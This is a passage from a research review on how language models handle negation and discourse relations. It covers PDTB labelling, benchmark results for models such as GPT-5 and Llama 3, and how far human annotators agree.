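Tan and Blanco (September 2026) studied whether training on negations makes small models better at understanding them. They collected 1.8 million training items from Wikipedia, divided equally between affixal negations, single words such as "not", and phrases such as "no longer". The models had to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Tan and Blanco then tested the models on CondaQA, a benchmark of questions about passages that contain negations. The encoder RoBERTa-large rose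 from 54.1% to 68.0% after training on affixal negations, and to 65.2% after training on single words. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters improved only slightly, from 58.9% to 59.6% and 59.1% respectively.

Most of RoBERTa's large gain did not depend on training with negation. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained it on sentence pairs without any negation, and it reached 63.9%, which accounts for about 70% of the gain, but the same training made the Llama model worse. The advantage of affixes over single words also comes partly from variety, since the affixal items contained 167 different negative words and the single-word items only 36. When each type was limited to six words, used equally often, RoBERTa scored 66.4% with affixes and 66.1% with single words. Affixes kept a clearer lead in the Llama model, 59.6% to 55.6%.

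Tan and Blanco compared kinds of training, so their results don't show whether models read "unhappy" better than "not happy" in the same sentence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. One item states that Savir must be at the party, then asks either "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" or the same question with "not correct". The expected answer to both is "no". Claude Opus 4.7 got 78% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" right, but 21% of those with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79% and 18%.

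These last two scores are far below chance, so the models must have read the questions in some consistent way. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" invites the listener to agree, much like "Isn't it correct ...?". If we reverse the answer key to fit this reading, Opus scores 79% and Sonnet about 82%, roughly the same as with "incorrect". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, which could account for nearly the whole gap in these two models, but it may not be the only cause. "Is it not probable that ...?" seems to invite agreement in the same way, yet the 29 models in the study averaged 57% on such questions, compared with 34% on those with "not correct" and "not valid". The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores reflect immediate answers.

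### When the prompt defines "not"

Some uses of language need a fixed convention for "not". Under the presumption of innocence, for example, a failure to prove guilt counts as innocence. Other conventions treat missing proof differently, and the choice can change the answer. Take two rules: "Kim is on duty if Mary is not. Mary is on duty if Kim is not." Two situations fit them, one with only Kim on duty and one with only Mary. Whether Kim is on duty depends on the convention:

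| Convention | How it works | Is Kim on duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept a claim that is true in at least one situation that fits the rules | Yes |
| Skeptical | Accept a claim only if it is true in all of them | No |
| Well-founded | Leave a claim undefined if it rests on an unresolved loop of negations | Cannot be determined |
| Negation as failure | Accept "not Mary" if the attempt to prove "Mary" fails | Cannot be determined, because the attempt goes round in circles |

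In *Not What You Meant* (September 2026), Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues generated 120 longer sets of rules, used logic software to find the correct answers, and told each model which convention to follow. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions correctly. OpenAI's older reasoning model o4-mini was nearly perfect on three of the conventions but scored 81% on the well-founded one. It typically identified the loop as undefined, then treated "undefined" as "false" in the next step.

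Three small, old open models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) did much worse, scoring between 31% and 74% depending on the convention. They also changed more than half of their answers when Bao and colleagues listed the same rules in a different order, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never changed theirs. The gap is at least partly due to the open models' age, since Gemma 4, a newer open model with 31 billion parameters, got 99% on the well-founded convention and 100% on negation as failure in a different version of the test. It scored lower on the credulous (86%) and skeptical (78%) conventions, where some of the problems require a long search.

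DeepSeek-R1's lowest score, 31% on the well-founded convention, also understates its reasoning. When the right answer was "undefined", its written reasoning reached that conclusion 80% of the time, but it gave the matching answer letter only 26% of the time.

The perfect scores come from artificial rules and a single size of problem, so the same models might still misapply a real rulebook. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the excluded answer in 40% of Yoon and colleagues' cases, but it made no mistakes on the artificial rules when the prompt defined "not" and it worked through the rules in writing. Its trouble with "What is not the capital of Spain?" is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to reason with negation.

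## Naming the relation between two sentences

Before anyone can score a system on how "Kim pushed Mary" connects to "She fell", people have to agree on a list of discourse relations and on when each one applies, just as the artificial rules needed a fixed convention for "not". For English, most researchers use the list from the Penn Discourse Treebank.

### The Penn Discourse Treebank

The PDTB is a collection of 2,312 *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators have labelled the discourse relations. According to *Fine-Grained Evaluation for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025), the 2008 version, PDTB 2.0, contains 40,600 relations. PDTB 3.0, from 2019, contains 53,631, and many of the new ones connect parts of a single sentence.

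Each relation has two arguments, the stretches of text that it connects. For an implicit relation, the annotators also write in a connective that would fit. Applied to the example text, the scheme gives:

| | Kim pushed Mary. She fell. | The teacher did not see it, so Kim was not punished. |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | Kim pushed Mary | The teacher did not see it |
| Second argument | She fell | Kim was not punished |
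| Connective | none (an annotator might add "so") | so |
| Level 1 | Contingency | Contingency |
| Level 2 | Cause | Cause |
| Level 3 | Result | Result |

The first level has four broad classes: Temporal, Contingency (which includes causes, conditions and purposes), Comparison and Expansion. The second level divides these into 17 types. The third level mostly gives the direction of the relation. "Result" means that the second argument is the effect. In "Mary fell because Kim pushed her", the second argument is the cause, so the third-level label would be "Reason".

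Both links get the same label, although the first could also count as Temporal. In *DiscoTrack*, Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025) use nearly the same two sentences as an example and name both relations, cause and precedence in time. The PDTB allows more than one label, but its annotators seldom used the option. *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) reports that 4.9% of implicit relations in PDTB 3.0 have more than one label.

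Shallow discourse parsing means finding and labelling such pairs without building a structure for the whole text. A complete shallow parser has to find the connectives and arguments itself. In most of the research below, the system receives the two arguments and only has to choose a label.

### Why a missing connective matters

Explicit relations are easy to classify because the connective usually identifies the relation. *Linguistic Cues for LLM-based Implicit Discourse Relation Classification* (Fan, Strube and Liu, 2026) cites a 2009 experiment by Emily Pitler and Ani Nenkova in which a program using only the connective put 85.8% of the explicit relations in PDTB 2.0 into the correct one of the four classes. Some connectives are ambiguous, such as "since", which can mark a cause or a time, but most are not.

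The reader has to infer an implicit relation from the content of the sentences. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a fragment mentions a flood of imports, and the next sentence reports that Japanese and European steelmakers are eagerly awaiting the end of trade restraints. The annotators added the connective "as" and labeled the relation Cause, because the steelmakers' eagerness is a reason to worry about imports. A fine-tuned language model labeled it Conjunction, meaning that the second sentence only adds another point. To see the causal link, a reader has to know that trade restraints keep foreign steel out.

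Not every implicit relation is this hard. *Fine-Grained Evaluation* fine-tuned three encoders on the implicit relations of PDTB 3.0 and scored each second-level type separately. These are the results of the best one, RoBERTa, on 12 of the 16 types tested:

| Type | How the arguments connect | Labelled examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One is the aim of the other | 1,352 | 92 |
| Substitution | One replaces the other, which is rejected | 450 | 71 |
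| Cause | One brings about the other | 5,785 | 70 |
| Conjunction | One adds a further point | 4,376 | 66 |
| Asynchronous | One happens after the other | 1,286 | 66 |
| Instantiation | One is an example of the other | 1,533 | 63 |
| Concession | One is unexpected, given the other | 1,494 | 60 |
| Contrast | They differ in some respect | 983 | 58 |
| Level-of-detail | One describes the other more fully | 3,361 | 58 |
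| Synchronous | They happen at the same time | 539 | 47 |
| Equivalence | They say the same thing in different words | 336 | 19 |
| Cause+Belief | One is evidence for the other | 202 | 16 |

Models recognize Purpose easily, largely because of grammar. PDTB 3.0 treats the link in "Mr. Jackson showed up at the affair as well to sign autographs" as implicit, although "to" makes it nearly explicit. An infinitive with "to" appeared in 98.7% of the Purpose examples that the models got right and in 46.5% of those they got wrong. Similarly, a negation appeared in 93.9% of the Substitution examples they got right and in 49.6% of those they got wrong.

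The study concludes that the models rely too much on such surface cues, but these percentages are weak evidence for that. In "Japan is not a political country. It is a bureaucratic country", the negation is part of what makes the relation a substitution, so a careful human reader would use it too. Showing that the models were taking a shortcut would require counting how often a negation led them to answer "Substitution" wrongly.

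A shortage of examples explains only some of the low scores, since Level-of-detail has 3,361 examples and is still among the harder types. To see how much more data would help, two annotators spent over a month labelling 7,102 more examples, mostly of the less common types. They took explicit relations, removed connectives such as "for example", and labelled what was left. RoBERTa's macro-F1 rose from 53 to 62, and its F1 on Cause+Belief rose from 16 to 54. But the new examples apparently went into the test data as well as the training data. These examples may be easier than natural implicit relations, because their writers thought a connective was needed, so the gain on the original PDTB could be smaller.

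### Four ways to choose a label

The simplest method is a fine-tuned classifier. An encoder reads both arguments together and represents them as a list of numbers, h. For each relation r, the classifier has its own list of weights, w, and combines the two into a score:

score(r) = w(r) · h

P(r) = e^score(r) / (the sum of e^score over all relations)

Suppose "Kim pushed Mary. She fell." gets a score of 3 for Contingency, 2 for Temporal, 1 for Expansion and −1 for Comparison. The formula turns these into probabilities of 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%. If the annotators chose Contingency, training adjusts the weights and the encoder to raise the 66%. Researchers often train a separate classifier for each level, so the answers can contradict each other. One classifier may predict Expansion while the other predicts Cause, which is a type of Contingency.

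A second method is the gap-filling described earlier. It resembles what PDTB annotators do with implicit relations, and it suits encoders because they first learn language by filling gaps. Its weak point is converting the connective into a relation, since a word like "as" can mark several. Wang and Wu call methods of this kind superior, but their own comparison on PDTB 2.0 doesn't support this. With four classes, the best earlier system that used gap-filling was 71.7% accurate, and the best one that didn't was 72.5% accurate.

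A third method is prompting. In Bu and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the two arguments, the full sentences they come from, and 17 labels, each with a one-line definition. The model answers with one of the labels. The drawback is that the model must infer how the annotators used the labels from those definitions alone.

Wang and Wu's own method, published in February 2026, trains a small system on explanations written by a larger model:

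1. The large model Qwen-long receives each sentence pair together with the correct label. It restates both sentences and explains why the label fits.
2. An encoder learns to predict the label, while a decoder attached to it learns to write the explanation. Both tasks change the encoder, so learning to explain can also improve its choice of label.
3. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks. At first the explanation has a weight of 0.6 and the label 0.4, because explaining takes longer to learn. Later the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.
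4. When tested, the system sees only the two sentences. It chooses a label and then explains its choice.

The explanations raised accuracy from 71.8% to 73.1%, or about 14 more correct answers on the 1,046 test pairs. Wang and Wu also had the system explain before choosing, but this made its choices considerably worse.

The explanations can be poor even when the label is right. In one test pair, Tokyo stocks fell by a "less-than-alarming" 1.8% and Hong Kong stocks fell by 6.5%. The system correctly chose Comparison, but it called the Tokyo result "less than analgamating" in its explanation. Human judges rated only the explanations that came with a correct label, and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5.

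### Fine-tuning larger models

Large language models got a bad reputation for this task because of ChatGPT's results. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy below 20% on PDTB 2.0 when ChatGPT was given no examples. The 50.2% in Wang and Wu's comparison comes from the same study, but in that test the prompt included examples and the model chose from only four classes.

Fan and colleagues instead fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and found that the larger one could compete with the encoders. They also gave the models hints about how words in the two arguments are related. Some hints came from WordNet, a database of word meanings that lists, for example, "include" and "exclude" as opposites. Others came from the larger Llama and covered less obvious links. In one pair, the first sentence defines tanks as weighing "25 tons or more" and the second mentions tanks "as light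 as 10 tons". Llama's hint described the contrast between the weights, which pointed to the correct label, Concession.

These are the results on the implicit relations of PDTB 3.0, with 14 second-level types:

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier encoder in the comparison | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 59.9 | 48.6 |
| The same with hints | 67.7 | 60.0 |
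| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 58.4 |
| The same with hints | 70.7 | 61.1 |

The paper's highest figures, 71.7% and 64.3, come from a more generous way of scoring. When a pair has two correct labels, the system gets credit for both if it finds either one.

Size clearly helps accuracy but helps macro-F1 less, probably because the rare types have too few examples even for a large model to learn from. The small Llama without hints did worse than the encoder, although it has far more parameters, so a general-purpose language model doesn't always beat a specialised one. Mehri, Li and Carenini (2025), in *Discourse Relation Recognition with Language Models Under Different Data Availability*, likewise found that neither small nor large models were consistently better.

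The hints helped the small model much more than the large one. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that explicit linguistic guidance matters more than size. But the large model wrote many of the hints, and some of the possible hints, such as "Cause-Effect" and "Claim-Justification", come close to naming the relation. So part of the small model's improvement may come from copying the large model's judgement. The WordNet hints avoid this problem, and by themselves they raised the small model's accuracy from 59.9% to 65.2%, about two-thirds of the total gain. Removing them from the large model slightly raised its macro-F1.

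The paper's abstract also reports gains of more than 10 F1 points on other kinds of text. To measure this, Fan and colleagues took the models trained on newspaper articles and tested them on political speeches, novels and Wikipedia. These are the changes in macro-F1 from adding hints:

| Model and level | Speeches | Novels | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, four classes | 20.4 → 37.9 | 44.4 → 49.4 | 13.1 → 42.2 |
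| 70 billion, four classes | 42.0 → 47.2 | 45.9 → 47.8 | 48.9 → 51.5 |
| 8 billion, second-level types | 24.7 → 29.3 | 23.2 → 26.7 | 37.9 → 43.1 |
| 70 billion, second-level types | 28.9 → 33.0 | 29.9 → 33.8 | 35.1 → 42.5 |

Only two of the twelve gains exceed 10 points, and both seem large because the baseline had failed. On Wikipedia, the small model without hints was right 38% of the time when choosing among four classes but 50% when choosing among the finer types. This is odd because the right type determines the right class. The four-class version had apparently failed on this material and may have been giving nearly everything the same label. The other ten gains, of 2 to 7 points, are a better guide to how much hints can help.

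Even with hints, the large model's macro-F1 on second-level types fell from 61 on newspaper text to between 33 and 43 on the other texts. An earlier system trained on examples from those genres scored only 23 to 26, so the drop may have come from harder-to-predict labels in this test set rather than from unfamiliar genres.

### Prompted models and the DISRPT labels

DISRPT 2025 was a competition for systems that analyse discourse. Its relation task combined 38 datasets in 16 languages, drawn from the PDTB, RST and four other frameworks. The organisers merged more than 300 labels into 17 so that one system could handle every dataset. However, the datasets sometimes use the same merged label in subtly different ways, according to *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes the winning system. A system may therefore need to know which dataset a pair comes from.

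Li and Carenini's benchmark, BeDiscovER, includes 8,757 pairs sampled from this competition. Relation labelling is one of its five tasks, alongside discourse markers, the order of events, the order of sentences and the structure of dialogues. The prompts include the language, framework, dataset and surrounding text, much as DeDisCo's input does, but the prompted models were given no labelled examples, while DeDisCo was trained on them.

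| Framework | GPT-5-mini, high effort | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, an international standard | 57 | 72 |
| Dependency structure | 51 | 77 |
| PDTB | 47 | 79 |
| RST | 47 | 65 |
| SDRT, which represents a text as a graph | 38 | 83 |
| eRST, an extension of RST | 36 | 72 |

The PDTB row includes datasets in several languages and mixes explicit with implicit relations, so neither score is comparable with the 71% above. The mixture also makes GPT-5-mini's 47% harder to explain. Many of these pairs contain a connective, and GPT-5-mini can certainly interpret common ones such as "because". In 2009, a program could place most explicit relations in the right class from the connective alone, although it had only four classes to choose from and had learned from labelled examples.

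Li and Carenini conclude that language models lack robust internal representations of discourse relations. GPT-5-mini may instead often understand how two sentences connect but choose a different label than the annotators would. Its scores varied little with how much training data a language had, while the fine-tuned systems did clearly better in languages with more. Both explanations fit this pattern, so telling them apart requires seeing what happens when the model learns more about the labels.

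### "Just" and "otherwise"

The discourse-marker task in BeDiscovER tests whether a model can identify how a word is used in a sentence. It covers two words with several uses. One is "otherwise", which can mean "because if not", as in "Take an umbrella, otherwise you'll get wet", or "apart from that", as in "It rained on Monday, but otherwise the week was dry". Li and Carenini tried one prompt with only the labels for the uses, a second that added definitions, and a third that also added an example of each use.

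On 294 sentences with "otherwise", GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 36% when given only the labels, 44% with definitions and 72% with examples. The sentences were the same each time, so at least half of its initial errors came from not knowing what the labels meant. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 22% to 31%.

An earlier experiment suggests that even weak models can distinguish the uses of "otherwise". The researchers used a language model's probabilities to measure how well phrases such as "because if not" fitted between the two clauses, instead of asking for a label. GPT-Neo, an old model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 56% this way, well above GPT-5-mini's 36% with the labels alone.

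The results are less clear for "just", which can mean "only", "recently" or "simply", among other things. On a set of 149 sentences, GPT-5-mini scored 57% with the labels alone and 63% with definitions, and examples added almost nothing. On another set of 90, its score rose from 62% to 66% with definitions and stayed there with examples. The remaining errors could be misreadings, or the uses of "just" may overlap too much for one example of each to separate them.

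### Causes and justifications

DiscoTrack tests the full GPT-5 as well as a smaller, older model. It covers 12 languages and several aspects of following a text, such as which people and things a text mentions most. Three of its 11 tasks are about discourse relations (scores in %):

| Task | GPT-4o mini, no examples | GPT-4o mini, with examples | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
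| Choose one of 17 relation labels | 28 | 29 | 48 | 38 |
| Mark the connectives in a sentence | 49 | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| Supply a missing connective | 14 | 19 | 12 | 23 |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o mini at marking connectives, which is surprising because this looks like the easiest of the three tasks. The task requires more than spotting words from a list. "As" is a connective in "As it was late, we left", but not in a sentence about an actress who became famous "as the star" of a film. In an instruction that begins "If you prefer larger cupcakes, then ...", the correct answer marks both "if" and "then". A model that marks only "if" has interpreted the sentence correctly but not followed the annotators' rules.

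Supplying a missing connective is harder to score fairly, because several often fit. Between "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City", the expected answer is "in order", but "so as" would work too. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the task is partly subjective. People also found it the hardest of the 11 tasks, though they still beat the models.

On the labelling task, GPT-5's most common mistake was to answer "explanation" when the correct label was "causal", which it did 222 times when given no examples. Bu and colleagues argue that the model recognises relations that "because" could express but doesn't distinguish causes from justifications. "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" gives a cause, while "This hat will fit because I've had the same one before" gives a justification, since owning a similar hat does not make this one fit.

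The distinction is real, but the prompt described it badly. It defined a causal relation as one where a unit shows the "cause or result" of the other, and an explanation as one where a unit provides "a reason, justification, or supporting information". A push that causes a fall is also a reason for it, so both definitions fit. Specially trained systems have trouble here too. Cause+Belief, the PDTB's closest equivalent to a justification, was RoBERTa's weakest type in the table above until RoBERTa was trained on more examples.

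This confusion explains only a small part of GPT-5's low score. The 222 cases are about 4% of the 6,000 test items, so accepting "explanation" for all of them would raise the score from 48% to about 52%. GPT-5 also often confused conjunction, which adds a new point, with elaboration, which expands on an old one. *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (2025) describes a study by Eichin and colleagues in which language models often mixed up elaboration, framing and explanation. Many of these labels are close in meaning, so an unfamiliar convention could plausibly account for a good share of the errors. But nobody has counted how many of GPT-5's answers a reader would accept as reasonable.

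GPT-5's score fell by 10 points when it was given examples, which is puzzling because examples should have helped if unfamiliar labels were the main problem. A few examples may not be enough to show how 17 labels work across 12 languages and many datasets, and they could mislead the model if it treats them as typical.

### Models newer than GPT-5

There seem to be no published scores for models newer than GPT-5 on the PDTB or similar data. Recent work still uses older models. *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification* (November 2026) used four language models to write about 18,000 labelled sentence pairs each, in both English and Urdu, as training data for smaller classifiers. Two of them were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both well over a year old by then.

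The closest evidence is GPT-5.5's performance on the Minecraft dialogues. Tomisaki and colleagues also tested it on the original English chat logs and got similar results to those in Japanese. Given four labelled dialogues as examples, it scored 0.73, not far below the fine-tuned model. Four complete dialogues contain many instances of the common relations, all labelled under the same rules, which may be why examples helped here and not in DiscoTrack. If newer models gained as much from a few fully labelled newspaper articles, they could also come close to the fine-tuned systems on the PDTB.

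## How far people agree on discourse relations

GPT-5-mini's low score on PDTB relations could come from misreadings or from defensible labels that the annotators did not choose. Which explanation is more likely depends partly on how often people agree with each other.

*Incorporating Annotator Uncertainty into Representations of Discourse Relations* (2023) gives an example from the European Parliament. One sentence states that 80% of the EU's inhabitants live in cities, and the next states that most jobs, companies and centres of education are there too. Some readers will take these as two separate facts about cities, which makes the relation a Conjunction. Others will conclude that the jobs are in cities because the people are, which makes it a Result. Both readings are reasonable, but one of them will be marked wrong in a test that allows only one correct label.

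### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of annotator agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. This can be high for a bad reason. If both people answer "elaboration" nearly every time, they will agree on most items without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if two people assigned labels at random, with each person using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

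Suppose two annotators label the same 100 sentence pairs:

| | B: elaboration | B: cause | B: contrast | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: elaboration | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| A: cause | 13 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| A: contrast | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total for B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 45 + 15 + 5 = 65 pairs, so p_o is 0.65. By chance, both would choose "elaboration" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, "cause" 9% and "contrast" 1%, so p_e is 0.46. Kappa is therefore 0.19 / 0.54, or 0.35, which means that their agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

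Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If both people use each of 17 labels equally often, chance agreement is only 6%, and the same 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.63.

### How often people disagree

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, expect two experts to disagree on about 44% of implicit relations. The PDTB shows very little of this disagreement because its annotators seldom gave a second label. The 44% figure comes from a study of TED talks that used different labels, so it may not apply exactly to newspaper articles.

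*Is there less agreement when the discourse is underspecified?* (Hoek, Scholman and Sanders, 2021) tested whether people disagree about discourse relations because no connective marks them. If so, agreement on relations with a vague connective should fall between agreement on those with a specific connective and those with none. People agreed more on explicit relations than on implicit ones, but agreement on relations with vague connectives did not reliably fall in between. The missing connective is therefore probably not the main source of disagreement.

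Yung and colleagues worked with DiscoGeM, a collection of sentence pairs from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and novels. Each pair has about ten labels, from a pool of 164 crowd workers in total. The workers chose a connective to put between the two sentences, without ever seeing the names of the relations. Each connective on their list stood for one of 29 fine-grained labels. They could also answer that there was no direct relation.

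The ten workers together gave each pair an average of 6.3 different labels. Yung and colleagues report an agreement rate of 0.40, which suggests that the most popular label usually got about four of the ten votes and the other six were spread over about five labels.

Experts would probably agree more than this. The crowd workers needed no knowledge of discourse relations, they saw only a sentence or two of context on either side, and many of the 29 labels are close in meaning. Still, a benchmark that keeps only the most popular label would often count most readers of a pair as wrong.

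### Why they disagree

Yung and colleagues took 100 pairs that the same three workers had labelled and looked for the reason whenever a worker's label matched neither of the other two. For this analysis, they used the 17 second-level labels instead of all 29.

| Result | Share of the 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Same label as at least one other worker | 35% |
| The relation is ambiguous | 31% |
| Annotation error | 11% |
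| A complicated sentence misled the worker | 10% |
| The task made a reasonable label hard to choose | 8% |
| Workers differed in noticing a subtle cue | 5% |

Nearly half of the labels that no other worker chose were due to ambiguity, and only about a sixth were errors. In one ambiguous pair of sentences, the first says that a man lowers a car window, and the second describes heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker read this as a concession, since the man opened the window although it was raining. Another read the two events as happening at the same time.

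However, it is not always clear whether a worker made an error or the text was difficult. One pair of sentences contrasts the narrator, whom a past event had crushed, with a friend whom it had set free. A worker labelled the pair as a sequence in time, apparently because the second sentence begins "After what happened". Yung and colleagues attribute this to the complicated sentence, but it looks like an ordinary misreading. Counting all such cases as errors would raise the share of errors from 11% to 21%.

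Workers also favoured different labels. Of three workers who labelled the same 100 pairs, one chose Conjunction most often, another Level-of-detail and the third Cause, each for 20% to 23% of the pairs. Some other workers in the collection used "no direct relation" to avoid deciding on hard pairs.

The way labels are collected also affects which ones people choose. In one pair of sentences from the European Parliament, a report is ready for a vote, and the speaker's group is determined to adopt it. The relation can reasonably be read as a condition, but the connective that stood for conditions sounded wrong between the two sentences, which discouraged workers from choosing it. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) had people annotate 1,200 implicit relations both by inserting a connective and by writing a question and its answer. Each method had its own strengths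 and weaknesses, so some apparent disagreement about a text may come from the annotation method.

People can disagree even when the text contains a connective. Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD*, gave five Czech annotators, mostly language students, 512 passages in which a word such as "however" links a sentence to the one before. The annotators decided which clause of the earlier sentence the word links back to. In one newspaper passage, the Polish politician Aleksander Kwasniewski emphasised that his country could not turn back from reform. The next sentence is "What is serious, however, is the public's lack of interest in public affairs." Some annotators thought Kwasniewski was still speaking, while others took the sentence as the journalist's comment.

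All five annotators agreed on 38% of the passages, and an average pair agreed on 64.9%. When they had only two clauses in the earlier sentence to choose between, all five agreed 48% of the time, compared with 27% when they had more. Five people guessing between two clauses would all agree only about 6% of the time, so these annotators were not guessing. More complex sentences led to more disagreement, but reported speech made no difference, though Nedoluzhko and colleagues had expected it to cause much of the disagreement.

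Disagreement does not prove that a text is ambiguous. Nedoluzhko and colleagues cite a 2019 study of coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Experts who checked a sample of its cases found real ambiguity in only about 9%, and attributed the other disagreements to mistakes and to limits of the labelling scheme and the software. Discourse relations may well be more ambiguous than coreference, but Yung and colleagues based their estimate on only 100 pairs and had to infer the workers' reasons.

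### Training on the spread of labels

If several labels are defensible, a system can learn from all of them. Take the earlier example in which a classifier gives "Kim pushed Mary. She fell." a probability of 66% for Contingency, 24% for Temporal and 9% for Expansion. Suppose that six of ten annotators chose Contingency, three Temporal and one Expansion. Ordinary training uses only the majority label, so it pushes the 66% towards 100%, exactly as it would if all ten had agreed. Training on the spread pushes it slightly down, to 60%, and raises Temporal to 30%. It does this by minimising

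loss = the sum over all relations r of q(r) × log(q(r) / P(r))

where q(r) is the share of annotators who chose r and P(r) is the model's probability for it. The loss is zero when the two match. The model thus learns that the reading in time is a reasonable one and not simply a mistake.

Yung and colleagues compared the two methods on RoBERTa-base, a small encoder. With 17 labels, training on the spread modestly raised its accuracy on the majority label, from 44% to 47%, and its macro-F1, from 0.24 to 0.28. The method helped more with predicting how divided people would be. By one standard measure, the distance between the predicted and actual spread fell by about a quarter with 17 labels and by more than four-fifths with five broad ones.

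Another of their models also learned each worker's habits. It correctly predicted which of the five broad labels a worker would choose 84% of the time, compared with 44% for a model that predicted the majority label and assigned it to every worker. Much of the disagreement over the broad labels therefore seems to come from stable preferences rather than carelessness. With 17 labels, the figures were only 44% and 28%, which Yung and colleagues attribute to workers being inconsistent on difficult pairs.

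### Knowing a relation and knowing a convention

*On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) gives the example "John missed the bus" and "He was late to work", which "therefore" could connect, and calls the relation "reason". The PDTB would label it Result because the second sentence gives the effect. The link is clear, but a model that answered "Reason" on a PDTB test would be wrong at the third level, because the correct label depends on the PDTB's naming convention as well as the relation.

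Sediqin and Argamon (2026), in *RAG-RST*, argue that the convention is what language models lack. In their view, a model can see that one clause expands on another, but does not know where the annotators drew the line between Elaboration and Background. They tried to supply the convention without any training:

1. An encoder turns each pair of text units in GUM, a corpus with RST labels, into a list of numbers.
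2. For a new pair, the system searches this collection for the most similar labelled pairs.
3. The prompt presents these examples with their labels, followed by the new pair, and a language model chooses a label.

The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, from 2024. The new pairs came from the RST Discourse Treebank, a different corpus.

| Labelled examples retrieved | F1 on relations |
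|---|---|
| None | 0.738 |
| 20 | 0.728 |
| 40 | 0.761 |
| 50 | 0.788 |
| 60 | 0.782 |
| 70 | 0.771 |

Fifty examples raised the score by five points, as we would expect if the model had been missing part of the convention. But twenty examples gave a slightly lower score than none, which is harder to explain. Sediqin and Argamon also point to the decline after fifty. They argue that the examples must be demonstrating a scheme, because more evidence about the new pair should never hurt. This doesn't follow, since the later examples are less similar to the new pair and could mislead the model whether they demonstrate a scheme or provide evidence about the pair.

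There are other reasons for caution. Sediqin and Argamon chose the number fifty using the same development split that the scores come from, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Different teams labelled the two corpora, so examples from GUM cannot show exactly how the annotators of the other corpus distinguished between labels. A score of 0.738 is also surprisingly high for a small model without examples, given that GPT-5-mini scored 47% on RST relations, although on different data. Most importantly, the experiment didn't separately measure whether Llama 3 understood the pairs, so the remaining errors could be of either kind.

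### Asking questions about the relation

Replacing the label with a question is one way to separate understanding from convention. *QADiscourse* (Pyatkin, Klein and colleagues, 2020) represents each relation as a question and its answer, both built from the text. For the example text, an annotator could write "What is the result of Kim pushing Mary?" and "After what did Mary fall?" Both questions have good answers, and the scheme allows several questions about the same two clauses, so annotators don't have to choose between cause and time. The scheme still depends partly on the PDTB, because its question templates correspond to PDTB relation types.

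Miao, Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a test for language models in *Discursive Socratic Questioning* (2024). They asked a model how the main events in two stretches of text were linked, then asked counterfactual questions and checked whether its answers were consistent. The best GPT model they tested reached only 41% of the ideal score on PDTB data. This is evidence of a real weakness in the models of that time, since a model that only had trouble naming relations should have done better. It is not conclusive, because the right answers still depended on the PDTB label, so a model with a different but defensible reading would lose points. The result also predates the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

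Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for circuits inside a language model, which are small sets of internal connections that can restore most of the model's performance on a task. Circuits of about 200 connections did this well for 13 PDTB relations. Li and Carenini cite the study as evidence that different labelling frameworks draw on the same linguistic skills. If that is right, models have some knowledge of relations that does not depend on any one set of labels. But the study used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and finding a circuit for a task does not measure how often the model gets the task right.

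### How much of the gap disagreement explains

A system can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not the highest score a system could reach. Suppose that 60% of annotators would label a pair Cause, 30% Asynchronous and 10% Conjunction. Two annotators chosen at random will agree 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of the time, but a system that always answers "Cause" will match a random annotator 60% of the time. Li and Carenini use human agreement as a stand-in for human performance, while acknowledging that it is an imperfect one.

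This helps explain how the best fine-tuned Llama could match 71% of the implicit labels in the PDTB, even though two experts might agree on only 56%. The PDTB's annotators also followed shared guidelines, which probably made them more consistent than the 56% suggests.

The scores of fine-tuned systems therefore limit how much error we can blame on inconsistent labelling. On explicit and implicit PDTB relations together, the best fine-tuned system scored 79, while GPT-5-mini scored 47. Inconsistent labelling can explain at most 21 of the 53 points that GPT-5-mini lost, and probably fewer, because the fine-tuned system must also have made some mistakes. GPT-5-mini lost the other 32 points on labels that a system could learn to predict.

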